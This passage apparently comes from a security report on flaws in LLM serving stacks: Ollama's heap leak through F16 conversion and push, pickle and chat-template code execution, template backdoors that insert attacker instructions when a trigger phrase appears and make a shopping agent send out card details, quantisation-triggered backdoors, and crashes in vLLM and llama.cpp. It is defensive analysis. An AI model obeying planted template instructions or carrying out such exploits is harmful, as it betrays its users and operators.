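The first 1,000 numbers come from the file, and the other 999,000 come from whatever the program has stored in the heap after that block. The converter writes 4 bytes for each number, so the result takes up 4,000,000 bytes, and all but 4,000 of them contain data from the server's memory.

### Why Go did not stop the read

Go's run-time checks would normally have crashed the program when it tried to read past the end of the data, which would have disrupted the server but leaked nothing.

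For an F16 tensor, Ollama passed the address of the data and the number of elements to a converter in ggml, the C library that does llama.cpp's arithmetic. C doesn't record how long a block of memory is, so the converter had to use the number it received without checking it.

Tensors already in F32 don't need that converter. For these, Ollama used unsafe.Slice, a Go function that builds a list from an address and a length supplied by the programmer. It is fast because it doesn't copy any data. Go still checks each access against the list's length, but here the length came from the file, so the check was useless.

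### Why the leaked bytes stay readable

The leaked bytes go through the same conversion as real weights, and most conversions would corrupt them by rounding. Cyera avoided this by supplying an F16 tensor and requesting F32.

Any two bytes can represent an F16 value. The letters "Hi", for example, represent the number 2,704. Ollama first converts the value to F32, which stores 2,704 exactly because it has more bits for both the size and the precision of a number. Ollama then converts from F32 to the requested format, which is also F32, so nothing changes. Whoever receives the file converts 2,704 back to F16 and gets "Hi".

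Almost all leaked bytes survive intact, though Hartmann (2026), in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*, writes that every one does. The exceptions arise because about 1.6% of two-byte patterns stand for "not a number" in a form that processors normally change by one bit during conversion. In plain English text, this affects only pairs ending in a vertical bar or a closing brace, and the attacker can easily repair them.

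The attack works much less well when it starts from an F32 tensor. The attacker has to request a different format, because otherwise Ollama copies the file's data without converting it. If the attacker requests F16, the converter stores any four lower-case letters as infinity, because read as one F32 number they come to at least 2^67, and the largest finite number F16 can store is 65,504.

Honest users have little reason to convert F16 to F32, because the file doubles in size without becoming more precise.

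### How the new file left the server

At this point the stolen data is still on the victim's disk. None of Ollama's main operations sends a model file back to the caller, but push uploads one to a registry.

The caller chooses a model's name when creating it. The name can include a registry's address, and push sends the model to that address. According to Cyera, Ollama did not check whether a model built from an uploaded file had an outside address in its name. The attacker could therefore put their own machine's address in the name and call push. That machine had to follow Ollama's upload protocol, but the attacker didn't need a password for the upload, the conversion or the push.

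The new model stays in the server's model list until somebody, possibly the attacker, deletes it. Rapid7 found entries with a bare IP address, and this attack could have left some of them. An ordinary pull from a hostile registry could have done the same, and the model list doesn't show which happened.

Even if only the owner can reach the server, converting a stranger's model file could trigger the read, which would copy part of the server's memory into the new model. That data would leave the machine only if the owner published the model, and the usual conversion to 4 or 8 bits would already have destroyed most of the text.

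### What a model server's heap contains

In Cyera's demonstration, three people on separate machines sent messages to a Llama 3.1 model on one Ollama server. The attacker uploaded a file that declared a shape of one million elements but held only a fraction of that data. The model file the attacker got back contained users' prompts, system prompts from other models, and environment variables.

| Data | How it gets into the heap | Did Cyera report recovering it? |
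|---|---|---|
| Prompts and earlier conversation | Clients send them with each chat request | Yes |
| System prompts | Ollama reads them from the stored model, or clients send them | Yes |
| Environment variables | The operating system passes them to the program when it starts | Yes |
| Results from an agent's tools, such as source code | The agent adds them to the conversation | No, but Cyera expects them there |
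| Memory addresses | The program uses them to find its own data | No |

The lawyer's request from the first section, for instance, would put parts of the contract in Ollama's heap. An attacker may still be able to read them after the request finishes, because a program normally leaves the old contents of freed memory in place until it reuses the space.

Environment variables can be unrelated to the model. Operators often use them to give programs API keys and passwords, which can stay in memory for as long as the program runs. trackr.live's *Ollama's GGUF Quantizer Bleeds Heap* reports that Cyera's published output included Amazon cloud access keys and a setting for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers presumably set up the test server themselves, so the output doesn't show how many real servers have cloud keys in memory.

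The damage depends on how many people share the server. On a personal computer, the heap contains one person's conversations. In Cyera's example, more than 10,000 employees of one company use the same Ollama server, so a stranger could read messages from any department. Connecting coding agents to the server makes the leak worse because they send it files that people wouldn't type into a chat.

According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, reading outside a block of memory can reveal addresses that make another flaw easier to exploit. Gerste did not have such addresses, and his attack worked only on a copy of Ollama where they were predictable.

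### Whether an attacker can read all of it

Cyera's demonstration doesn't show that an attacker can leak "the entire Ollama process memory" or extract the whole heap with three requests, as Cyera claims. A tensor of one million F16 numbers gives the attacker at most 2 MB, starting wherever Ollama put the file's data. The converter reads only forwards, so the attacker can't reach anything stored before that block.

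The attacker can declare a larger tensor, but the server must then reserve twice as much memory for the F32 result as the converter reads, so a 10 GB read would need at least 20 GB. A program's memory also has gaps, and the operating system stops the program if the converter reaches one. The attacker then gets nothing from that attempt, and the restart clears the old conversations.

Repeating the attack gets more data, as Hartmann points out, because Ollama may put the block somewhere else each time. Suppose the heap is 200 MB and each read covers a random 1% of it. After k reads, the attacker can expect to have seen this share:

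1 − 0.99^k

This gives 63% after 100 reads and 95% after 300. The real figures would probably be lower, because programs tend to put blocks of similar size near each other, so the attacker would often see the same areas again. But users keep sending new messages, and an attacker who returns every few minutes can also collect those. Neither Cyera nor Hartmann reports how much memory repeated reads recovered.

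Ollama runs each loaded model in a separate process with its own memory, so even reading the server's whole heap would not expose the model weights or KV cache held in that process.

The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that an attacker can take large samples of the main program's heap, as often as they like, but can't choose what the samples contain. This limit makes little practical difference to an operator whose server was open to strangers, because nobody can tell afterwards which parts leaked. Cyera's advice to replace every key that the server had in memory is therefore sound.

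The name Bleeding Llama recalls Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014. A client could send OpenSSL a short message, say that it was much longer, and ask for it back. OpenSSL then returned up to about 64 KB, including whatever came after the message in memory. Like Ollama, it failed to check a length supplied by the attacker. Heartbleed was easier to exploit because the stolen data came back in the reply, whereas the Ollama attack takes three requests and needs an outgoing connection. Heartbleed also affected a large share of the web's encrypted servers. However, the Ollama read in the example above is about 30 times as long as Heartbleed's maximum.

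### The fix in version 0.17.1

Ollama's developers released version 0.17.1 on 24 February 2026. According to the CVE Program, this version checks the file before reading a tensor and checks the data again before converting it.

The file check adds a tensor's declared size to its offset and makes sure the total doesn't exceed the file's length. In the example, the tensor should end 2,000,000 bytes after it starts, but the file ends after 2,000, so Ollama rejects the file.

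Before conversion, Ollama checks the length of the data it has loaded. Ollama's *Commit graph*, a log of changes to the conversion code, describes the check as a way to make sure that sizes match "what is expected based on the shape". In the example, Ollama compares 2,000 bytes with 2,000,000 and stops before converting the data.

Either check would have prevented this attack, but having both is sensible. The file check adds an offset, and unless the code guards against overflow, a huge offset could make the total wrap round to a small number, as it did in llama.cpp. The check before conversion doesn't depend on that addition because it measures the block the converter is about to read.

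The official record lists every version before 0.17.1 as affected, which may be too broad. According to Ollama's log, the developers moved conversion into Go code on 6 May 2025, less than ten months before the fix. Earlier versions used different code, and it's unclear from the record whether that code had the same mistake. Even if it didn't, those versions have other serious flaws that are reason enough not to run them.

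The fix also doesn't cover every length in a GGUF file. NVD's *CVE-2026-65315 Detail* describes the crash from the previous section, but nothing in the entry suggests that this flaw leaks memory.

### A second CVE for the same mistake

On 22 April 2026, CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, published a warning about Ollama's conversion code. *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) lists the flaw as CVE-2026-5757 and credits Jeremy Brown, who found it with the help of AI. The attack is nearly the same as Cyera's. A file overstates how many elements it contains, so Ollama copies heap memory into a new model, which the attacker then obtains through Ollama's push function. CERT/CC wrote that "a patch is not yet available".

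CERT/CC blames unsafe.Slice, which Ollama used for F32 tensors, while Cyera's attack used an F16 tensor and the C converter. In the source code of version 0.9.0, these are two branches of the same function, and both take the number of elements from the declared shape without comparing it with the data. CVE-2026-5757 and CVE-2026-7482 therefore describe the same missing check, although the F32 branch would turn much of the stolen text into infinities or zeros.

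The fix in 0.17.1 should work for both branches. Its file check rejects the incomplete tensor whatever its format, and its length check comes before the unsafe read that CERT/CC describes. CVE-2026-5757 was therefore almost certainly fixed two months before CERT/CC said there was no patch. CERT/CC had notified Ollama on 9 February but couldn't reach the developers to coordinate, so it may not have known about the new version.

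None of the official entries confirms this. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026), published on 26 June, lists only version 0.13.5 as affected, gives no fixed version and doesn't mention CVE-2026-7482. CERT/CC still had not revised its warning in September. Sharma (2026) opened a ticket about the flaw, *CVE-2026-5757 ollama*, for the Linux distribution Fedora in July, and its fixed-version field was still empty in mid-August. In its own *CVE-2026-5757* entry, Red Hat suggests only restricting network access.

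The CVE record lists a use-after-free among the causes, and CERT/CC says an attacker may be able to write to heap memory, but neither gives details. The function in version 0.9.0 has no obvious write outside its own memory, so CERT/CC may mean only that Ollama writes the leaked data into the new model. If Brown did find a separate use-after-free, the length checks might not fix it.

The incomplete entries can mislead anyone who relies on an automatic scanner. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-5757* shows NVD's list of affected versions, which stops at 0.13.5. A scanner that uses that list would miss the vulnerability in 0.17.0, which also lacks the fix. Someone with a current version could also wrongly believe that no fix exists. Releasebot lists version 0.40.17 on 21 November 2026, much later than the version with the checks.

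### Red Hat's assessment and the 9.1 score

The severity scores for this flaw differ mainly because analysts disagree about whether the attack makes the server unavailable. They all rate the loss of confidentiality as high.

| Flaw | Source | CVSS version | Effect on availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-7482 | CVE Program | 3.1 | High | 9.1 (critical) |
| CVE-2026-7482 | CVE Program | 4.0 | High | 8.8 (high) |
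| CVE-2026-7482 | Red Hat, score table | 3.1 | High | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-7482 | Calculated from Red Hat's written statement | 3.1 | Low | 8.2 (high) |
| CVE-2026-5757 | CVE Program | 3.1 | None | 7.5 (high) |

The Linux vendor Red Hat rates CVE-2026-7482 "Important", one level below its highest rating. The score table on its page copies the 9.1, which conflicts with the page's written statement that the effect on availability is limited because the attack may not force the system to restart. With a limited effect on availability, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives 8.2. Red Hat marks its scores as preliminary.

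The higher rating for availability is reasonable, because an attacker can declare a tensor so large that the server crashes, and can do it again after every restart. An attacker stealing data from memory would try to avoid a crash, since it interrupts the theft, but a base score has to cover everything the flaw allows, including deliberate disruption.

OSV's *GO-2026-5748* (2026), an entry for Go developers, describes a possible crash but doesn't mention the leak. A developer who read only that entry could keep using the stolen keys, believing that restarting the server had repaired the damage.

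The 9.1 score is also based on an attacker who can reach the server over a network, so it fits a shared or exposed server much better than a laptop where Ollama listens only on its default loopback address.

There is little evidence of real attacks. The US agency CISA noted no known exploitation when the record for CVE-2026-7482 appeared on 4 May 2026. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-5757* (2026) had found no reports of attacks under the other CVE number by 8 November. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because the server keeps running after a successful theft and the attacker can delete the model that carried the data out.

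## Model files that carry instructions

The harmful files in the previous two sections all contained a false or contradictory number, so a loader that checked every number would have rejected them. A correctly formed model can also help an attacker. It may contain a program that the server runs, or its weights may behave well in the format people test but badly in the format they use.

### Pickle and safetensors

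Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a popular library for building models, saves weights in it by default, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python carries out in order, as it reads the file, to rebuild the saved object. These instructions can import a function by name and call it with values from the file. The function might assemble a tensor from its numbers, but in a malicious file it might run system commands before anyone has sent the model a question. The Python documentation warns users to open only pickle data they trust.

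The safetensors format removes these instructions. A safetensors file contains the name, shape and position of each tensor, followed by the tensors' values. The program that reads the file can still have memory errors like those in GGUF loaders, but the format has no way to encode a function call. Hugging Face recommends safetensors as the secure alternative to pickle and reports that the security company Trail of Bits has audited it.

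Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories less than a year old with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). *PickleBall* (2025) followed popular repositories over time and found that 21% offered their models only as pickle. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that new models are moving to other formats while people keep using old models. A study cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026) found that monthly downloads of pickle repositories rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Developers who add a safetensors copy often leave the pickle file beside it, so a program may still load the pickle file.

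### What pickle scanners miss

Scanners read a pickle file without running it and report suspicious imports. Qin and colleagues tested three scanners on 715 files, nearly all of them harmless.

| Scanner | Files it managed to scan | False alarms among the harmless files it scanned |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

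The scanners raise false alarms because they classify functions mainly by name, and harmless models import some of the same functions as malicious ones. Hugging Face had labelled 21 of the files "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in any of them. An operator who sees that many false alarms will probably start to ignore the warnings.

The scanners also missed real attacks. Seven of the test files packed the pickle data in a way that the machine-learning library could open but none of the three scanners could. Two others altered a lookup table and then imported a function by its number in that table, so the function's name never appeared in the import. ModelScan passed both files, and PickleScan flagged them only because it didn't recognise the import of the table.

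Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces what each imported function would do, without running it, and uses a language model to check whether that behavior fits with rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in a larger collection and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but Qin and colleagues assembled the collection themselves, so the result needs repeating on attacks that DITTO's designers haven't seen.

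A restricted loader reads the pickle file but permits only functions on an approved list, as PyTorch's weights-only mode does, so it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It also blocks some safe models. The loader from the PickleBall study rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

### Trusting a model's own Python code

Safetensors makes only the weights file safe. A repository on Hugging Face can also contain Python source code, which developers include when their model has a design that the standard library doesn't support yet. The model's configuration file specifies which code to load, and vLLM's --trust-remote-code option allows that code to run. An operator who turns it on lets whoever controls the repository run code on the server, which is the risk safetensors was meant to remove.

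Leaving the option off did not always protect the server. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) describes how vLLM loaded code named in the configuration without checking the option first, so the attacker's code ran when the server started. vLLM's developers fixed that flaw, CVE-2026-22807, and an earlier, similar one, CVE-2025-66448. In March 2026, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) reported a third, CVE-2026-27893. The code for two model families, Nemotron and Kimi, set the Hugging Face library to trust remote code regardless of what the operator had chosen. vLLM 0.18.0 fixes this.

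The same thing went wrong each time because vLLM loads parts of a model in many places, each has to apply the operator's choice, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. A pickle scanner doesn't help because the harmful code is ordinary source code in a separate file. People can read that code before loading the model, more easily than they could read a pickle file, but few operators will.

### Chat templates as programs

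The weights in a GGUF file are only data, but the chat template that often comes with them is a program. It is usually written in Jinja2, a language with loops, conditions and functions for handling text, and the server runs it for every chat request. Qin and colleagues class GGUF with safetensors as a format that holds only data, which is a fair description only of the weights.

A Jinja2 template should only produce text, but every Python object has links to the code behind it, and a template can follow these links to a function that runs system commands. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks such links, but the programmer has to turn it on. Inserting code into a template that a server then runs is called server-side template injection.

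llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, had this flaw in 2024. According to MITRE's *CVE-2024-34359*, it took the template from the GGUF file's metadata and ran it without the sandbox to build the prompt. Anyone who loaded a malicious file and started a chat therefore ran the attacker's code. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) gives the flaw a severity of 9.6.

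Two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang. In April 2026 CERT/CC warned that the server's reranking endpoint, which sorts documents by how well they match a question, ran the model's chat template without the sandbox. The attacker has to get the operator to load a malicious GGUF file, but doesn't have to contact the server afterwards. The next reranking request runs the attacker's code, even if it comes from an employee searching the company's documents.

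CERT/CC recommended switching to the sandboxed mode. When it last revised its warning, on 27 April, SGLang's maintainers had not replied. They accepted a fix two days later and included it in version 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760*, lists a single snapshot of the code as affected instead of a range of versions, so operators can't tell from it which releases are safe.

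A scanner that reads templates has a good chance of catching this kind of attack, because a template that only formats a conversation does not need to look up system functions.

### Templates that obey the sandbox

The sandbox keeps a template from accessing the operating system, but the template can still add text to the prompt. An attacker can plant this text through a browser, as in the NemoClaw attack, or by publishing a GGUF file that contains it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested the second method on eighteen models by adding fewer than ten lines to each template, without changing the weights. If the user's message contained a chosen phrase, the template placed the attacker's instructions before the operator's system prompt. Otherwise it produced the same prompt as the original template.

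In one test, the phrase "please answer precisely" triggered an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Accuracy barely changed without the phrase, so an operator who tried out the model before using it would probably notice nothing.

In another test, a shopping agent with a poisoned template reached the checkout page of a mock shop. In all four trials it sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. The test was small, and the attack works only if the model follows the planted instruction. On AgentDojo, a standard set of security tests for agents, the attack worked in 61% and 69% of cases for two models but 19% for a third, Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B often kept to the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, and Fogel and colleagues don't regard this as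 a safety feature. *BadTemplate* (2026) reports tests of the same kind of attack on nine models.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded files with poisoned templates to Hugging Face, and its scans raised no warning. The scans look for known malware, dangerous pickle instructions and flaws in binary code, but the lines added to the templates use only ordinary Jinja2 statements. The harm comes from the meaning of the English text those lines insert.

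A better check is to compare the template with the one the model's developer published, which reveals any added lines. Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale because it also flags legitimate changes, such as a company's own safety instructions. But it looks practical from their own figures. The 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates in April 2026, few enough for the platform to have people review each one and then review only new ones. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio had promised a fix when the paper appeared.

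### A model's name in a shell command

CVE-2025-23316 in NVIDIA Triton let an attacker run commands through a model's name, without a template or pickle file. To start a model written in Python, Triton built a command for the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, and included the model's name exactly as received. A shell treats certain characters as the end of one command and the start of another, so a name containing those characters could add a command of the attacker's choice.

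GCVE's *CVE-2025-23316* (2025) places the flaw in the operations that NVIDIA's Triton server uses to load and unload models. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz used it at Pwn2Own Berlin after their Ollama flaw disappeared before the contest. They sent Triton a normal request to load a model, with a command inside the model's name, and gained full control of the machine. NVIDIA already knew of the flaw, so the organisers treated the entry as a duplicate and paid $15,000. NVIDIA disclosed the flaw in September 2025. In a notice, the UAE Cyber Security Council gives the flaw's severity score as 9.8 and tells administrators to install Triton 25.08.

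The 9.8 severity score applies to a server that accepts such requests from anyone. Triton rejects them by default, so only servers whose operators had allowed them should have been open to this attack. Operators have good reasons to allow them, such as changing models without a restart.

Scanning the model's weights can't reveal this attack, because the harmful text is in the request or the settings. Only the server can check the name, at the moment it uses it. It can reject names with unexpected characters or, better, start the program directly and pass the name as a separate value, so that no shell interprets it. Ollama made a similar mistake by not checking digests.

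### Weights that turn bad when converted

Quantisation rounds weights, so many different weights end up with the same value. Suppose a format can store 0.10 and 0.20 but nothing in between. Weights of 0.11 and 0.14 both become 0.10, so an attacker can change one into the other without affecting the converted model. This lets the attacker build a model that behaves well before conversion and badly afterwards.

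In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) were the first to do this for GGUF's k-quants, the family of formats people most often use to shrink models. They trained a model to misbehave, converted it, and recorded the rounded value of every weight. Then they retrained the full-precision model to behave well, but let each weight move only between its old value and its rounded value. In the example, a weight of 0.14 could move down as far as 0.10. The retraining repaired the full-precision model, but most weights still rounded to the values that made the converted model misbehave.

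k-quants make this harder than simple rounding does. They choose the available values separately for each small block of weights, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. Egashira and colleagues therefore froze the weights that have the most influence on that choice, which left roughly 75 to 82% free to move. They also wanted one model to work against nine formats, from 2 to 6 bits per weight. One format may round a weight up and another may round it down, which leaves no direction that suits both, so they allowed each weight slightly more room.

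They tested the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The table gives the Llama results for the attack on all nine formats at once.

| Behaviour | Clean model, full precision | Attacked model, full precision | Attacked model, converted (range over nine formats) | Largest increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code with a detectable security flaw | 28.5% | 0.0% | 55.6–88.7% | 88.7 |
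| Mentions McDonald's, the planted content | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23.9–85.9% | 85.0 |
| Refuses a harmless request | 0.7% | 1.6% | 21.1–31.7% | 30.1 |

The increases of 88.7, 85.0 and 30.1 points are the largest among the nine formats, and some are much smaller. The increase for insecure code is high partly because the attacked model wrote unusually safe code before conversion. Compared with the clean model, the increase in the worst format is about 60 points. But the attacked model's perfect score at full precision is part of the danger, because it would make that model look like the better choice.

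The attacker can publish the full-precision model, and someone with no bad intentions may convert it to GGUF and share the result. The attacker must be the source of the weights, so a conversion of the original developer's unaltered model carries this risk only if that developer is the attacker.

A file scanner finds nothing in either version because both contain only valid numbers. A matching digest only confirms that the file is the one the attacker published. The model itself has to be tested in the form that will run on the server. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) explains that the attack relies on people testing the model at full precision and converting it afterwards.

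Adding a little random noise to the weights before conversion can also break the attack, because it pushes some weights across a rounding boundary. Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount depends on the model. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model needed ten times as much noise as Llama before it produced safe code again. That amount did Qwen little harm but noticeably damaged Llama's answers. The researchers found the right amount by checking whether the attack still worked, which an ordinary operator can't do. *ReQOR* (2026), a more recent defence, is designed for a defender who doesn't know whether a model is compromised or what it might do.

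*AGENTQ* (2026) later extended the attack to agents that use tools. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) also extended it, by hiding the behaviour in an adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts an existing model. Even a base model from a trusted developer can therefore misbehave once someone adds the adapter.

Some behaviours are easier to find by testing than others. A few dozen questions would expose a model that keeps mentioning McDonald's. A model that writes insecure code is harder to spot, because a single bad program would not look suspicious when even the clean Llama model wrote flawed code in more than a quarter of the tests.

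## Flaws triggered by requests and by traffic between machines

An attacker can exploit a server that mishandles ordinary requests, even without a harmful model file. A request can contain numbers, images and sound that the server has to unpack, often while answering other users. When a model runs on several machines, an attacker can also exploit the messages between them.

### Cyera's audit of llama.cpp

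Tokarev and Itach chose Android apps, web requests and GGUF metadata for their August 2026 audit because each passes something to llama.cpp's native code. They call these handovers trust boundaries. Errors are common there because code on one side may assume that an object in memory still exists after code on the other side has freed it.

Tokarev and Itach found ten flaws. After they failed to complete the disclosure process with llama.cpp's maintainers, the company VulnCheck assigned ten CVE numbers between CVE-2026-43622 and CVE-2026-43632. Tokarev and Itach's report lists the Android flaw under a number outside that range, CVE-2026-70640, so the list and the count don't quite match.

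On 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still unpatched in build b9445. They included both use-after-free flaws in llama-server, an unchecked multiplication in the function that sets aside memory for a batch of tokens, and an overflow in the code that restores a saved KV cache. Tokarev and Itach published their own patches for all five. llama.cpp had passed build b12600 by late November, so the June check does not reliably show which flaws remain in the current version.

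Tokarev and Itach's most complete attack was on llama.cpp's sample Android app. One thread (a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others in the same memory) could free the memory holding a conversation's state while another thread was still using it, for example when the user left the chat screen. They used this flaw to run code with the app's privileges. llama.cpp's developers replaced the sample in December 2025, but dozens of other projects had copied the old one.

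### Unloading a model that is still in use

The llama-server flaws, including the use-after-free from the first section, have the same cause. They involve the option to unload an idle model, which is useful when several models are used in turn on one graphics card. One thread handles a request and another decides when to unload, and the two conflict over access to the vocabulary, the list the engine uses to turn text into tokens.

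| Step | Thread handling a request | Thread managing idle models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that the model is loaded, which it is | Waits |
| 2 | Starts to read and unpack the request | Finds that the idle period has run out |
| 3 | Is still unpacking | Frees the model, including its vocabulary |
| 4 | Looks up the text in the vocabulary at its old address | Waits for the next request |

Each thread would work correctly alone. The request thread checks the model's state once and releases its lock, the mechanism that makes other threads wait, before it has finished using the model. The unloading code also leaves the vocabulary's old address in place, so the request thread can still use it. A fix must clear that address and hold the lock until the lookup is finished.

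CVE-2026-43631 covers requests that generate text. CVE-2026-43632 covers operations such as counting tokens or ranking documents. These operations use the vocabulary without joining the server's main queue, which makes the collision easier to cause.

In about one in a hundred attempts on Linux, Tokarev and Itach got their own data into the freed memory before the server read it, which made the server read from an address they had chosen. They did not go on to run code. To do that, an attacker would also need to know where the program's parts were in memory and build a fake vocabulary that survived the server's later reads. A failed attempt tends to crash the server, which an owner might notice. The score of 9.2 therefore reflects what the flaw might allow, which is much more than the test showed.

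One of the other ten flaws, CVE-2026-43630, reveals memory addresses. But according to Red Hat's *Bug 2512355 (CVE-2026-43630)* (2026), the attacker must be able to write to the folder where the server saves its state, and the addresses appear in the server's logs. Red Hat lists only builds b5702 to b7653 as affected, and the unloading flaw first appeared in b7492. An anonymous caller would therefore rarely be able to combine the two flaws.

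Another llama-server flaw doesn't depend on timing. A request can set how many old tokens the server should drop when a conversation outgrows the space available. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-21869* (2026), the server didn't check for negative numbers, and a negative number made it write outside its memory. No fix existed when the record appeared in January 2026.

### Embeddings, images and sound in vLLM

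vLLM is written largely in Python, but it passes much of what callers send to native libraries. CVE-2025-62164 arose in this way. Besides text, vLLM accepts embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model computes from tokens before doing anything else with them. A client that has already computed them can send them as a stored tensor.

The tensor may be sparse, meaning it lists only the nonzero values and their positions. To expand it, PyTorch sets aside memory for the full shape and writes each value in its place. If the shape has 1,000 places and the file lists a value at position 5,000, PyTorch writes that value into memory that belongs to something else. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-62164*, PyTorch 2.8.0 turned off the check on these positions by default. vLLM's developers had relied on that check. They fixed the flaw in version 0.11.1.

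This flaw is similar to the mistake with layer numbers that Gerste exploited in Ollama. Gerste could only change single bits, but NVD's entry puts this flaw in a class where the attacker chooses both what to write and where. OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) gives a score of 8.8 on the assumption that the attacker has some privileges. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62164* describes the path as unauthenticated, which fits vLLM's default of requiring no key. Without the need for privileges, the score would rise to 9.8.

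A later attack included a way to get the memory address that Gerste had lacked. When vLLM received an invalid image, its error message included a heap address, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*. Mondoo's *A chain of vulnerabilities in vLLM allow Remote Code Execution (RCE)* describes how an attacker could combine this leak with an overflow in the JPEG 2000 decoder of OpenCV, an image library, to run commands on the server. The attacker only had to send a link to a malicious video. Setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, because it also worked through /invocations, which doesn't require a key. Only servers running a model that accepts video were at risk, and version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

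Some requests can stop a server just by using up its memory. A single-colour picture of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels may be a file of only a few megabytes, but it takes 2.7 GB in memory at 3 bytes per pixel. Image libraries therefore refuse pictures above a certain size. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) traces CVE-2026-116177 to vLLM's code for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images. When that code started, it changed the size limit for the whole program, and an anonymous caller could then send images that exhausted the server's memory. Servers that never load such a model are presumably safe, although every version from 0.10.2 to 0.24 counts as affected.

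Ferris writes in late October that the patch came out that week, but it must be older, because vLLM's developers released version 0.30.0 on 22 September. Anyone who had kept vLLM up to date was already protected.

vLLM had the same problem with other media. It rejected audio files over 25 MB but didn't limit their size after decoding, and Corgea's *vLLM* reports that a 25 MB file expanded to about 14.9 GB, roughly 600 times as much. OSV's *CVE-2026-5497* (2026) describes requests with an unlimited number of video frames. As with GGUF files, the size that matters is the one the data will have in memory, and each type of input needs its own limit.

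### Requests that do harm only in combination

A test that sends one request at a time can't find an error like the one in llama-server. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a program built to look for faults that depend on timing. GRIEF works like an ordinary fuzzer but alters a timetable of requests rather than the contents of a file. It moves requests closer together or further apart, cancels some midway, disconnects clients, and splices parts of one timetable into another. It keeps the timetables that put the server under unusual strain and alters them again.

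GRIEF looks for crashes, long delays and changed answers. Changed answers are the hardest to judge because a model may answer the same prompt differently for harmless reasons. GRIEF repeats the run with random choice switched off and finds the first token that differs. It attributes the difference to rounding if the original token was almost as likely as the new one. If the original token was much less likely, something other than the prompt probably influenced the answer.

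Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF on vLLM and SGLang for eight hours each. They report 15 flaws, although their breakdown adds up to 13: seven in which requests corrupted shared data, four slowdowns and two crashes. The engines' developers confirmed ten, and two have CVE numbers.

One of these flaws, CVE-2026-7141, made a model give wrong answers to other users. Zhao and colleagues had a model solve school mathematics problems alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the flaw. In one problem, a woman receives 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model gave the correct total of 87 when it solved the problem alone, but answered 63 in all ten trials with the trigger because it left out the 24. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

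The paper's own experiments cast doubt on its description of one symptom as a value copied from another request. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit, so the attacker had no control over what the victim read. In a second published example, the model reached the correct answer of 20 but kept rechecking it until it ran out of room, and the marking program took the last number it found, 40, as the answer. Zhao and colleagues show that the corruption happens, but they don't report what share of answers changed, so their experiment doesn't establish how often a user would encounter it.

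The slowdown is better documented. Eight clients normally received the first token of a vLLM answer in about 12 milliseconds. Another client then spent 47 minutes sending valid but awkward requests one at a time. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, typically after 19 seconds. Service returned to normal when the awkward requests stopped. Those requests had slowed the loop that schedules work for every user, so a fair queue would not have helped. The test used a very small model on a fast graphics card, which rules out an overloaded card as the cause but does not show how severe the slowdown would be with a larger model.

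GRIEF crashed SGLang within about two minutes by mixing requests for a base model and for two adapters. The mixture made SGLang's list of active adapters differ from the adapters it had loaded. SGLang accepted each kind of request by itself, so a filter that inspects requests one by one would have passed all of them. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the logs just before it looked normal.

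### Why one model needs several machines

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 GB at one byte each. A common server configuration with eight 80 GB H100 graphics cards has 640 GB of graphics memory, which must also hold the KV cache. The operator therefore has to spread the model over at least two such servers or shrink it.

Each machine can hold different layers of the model or a slice of every layer. With slices, the machines exchange results at every layer for every token. Large installations may also use some machines to process prompts and others to generate answers, copying the KV cache from one group to the other. People with less money also split models across several ordinary computers.

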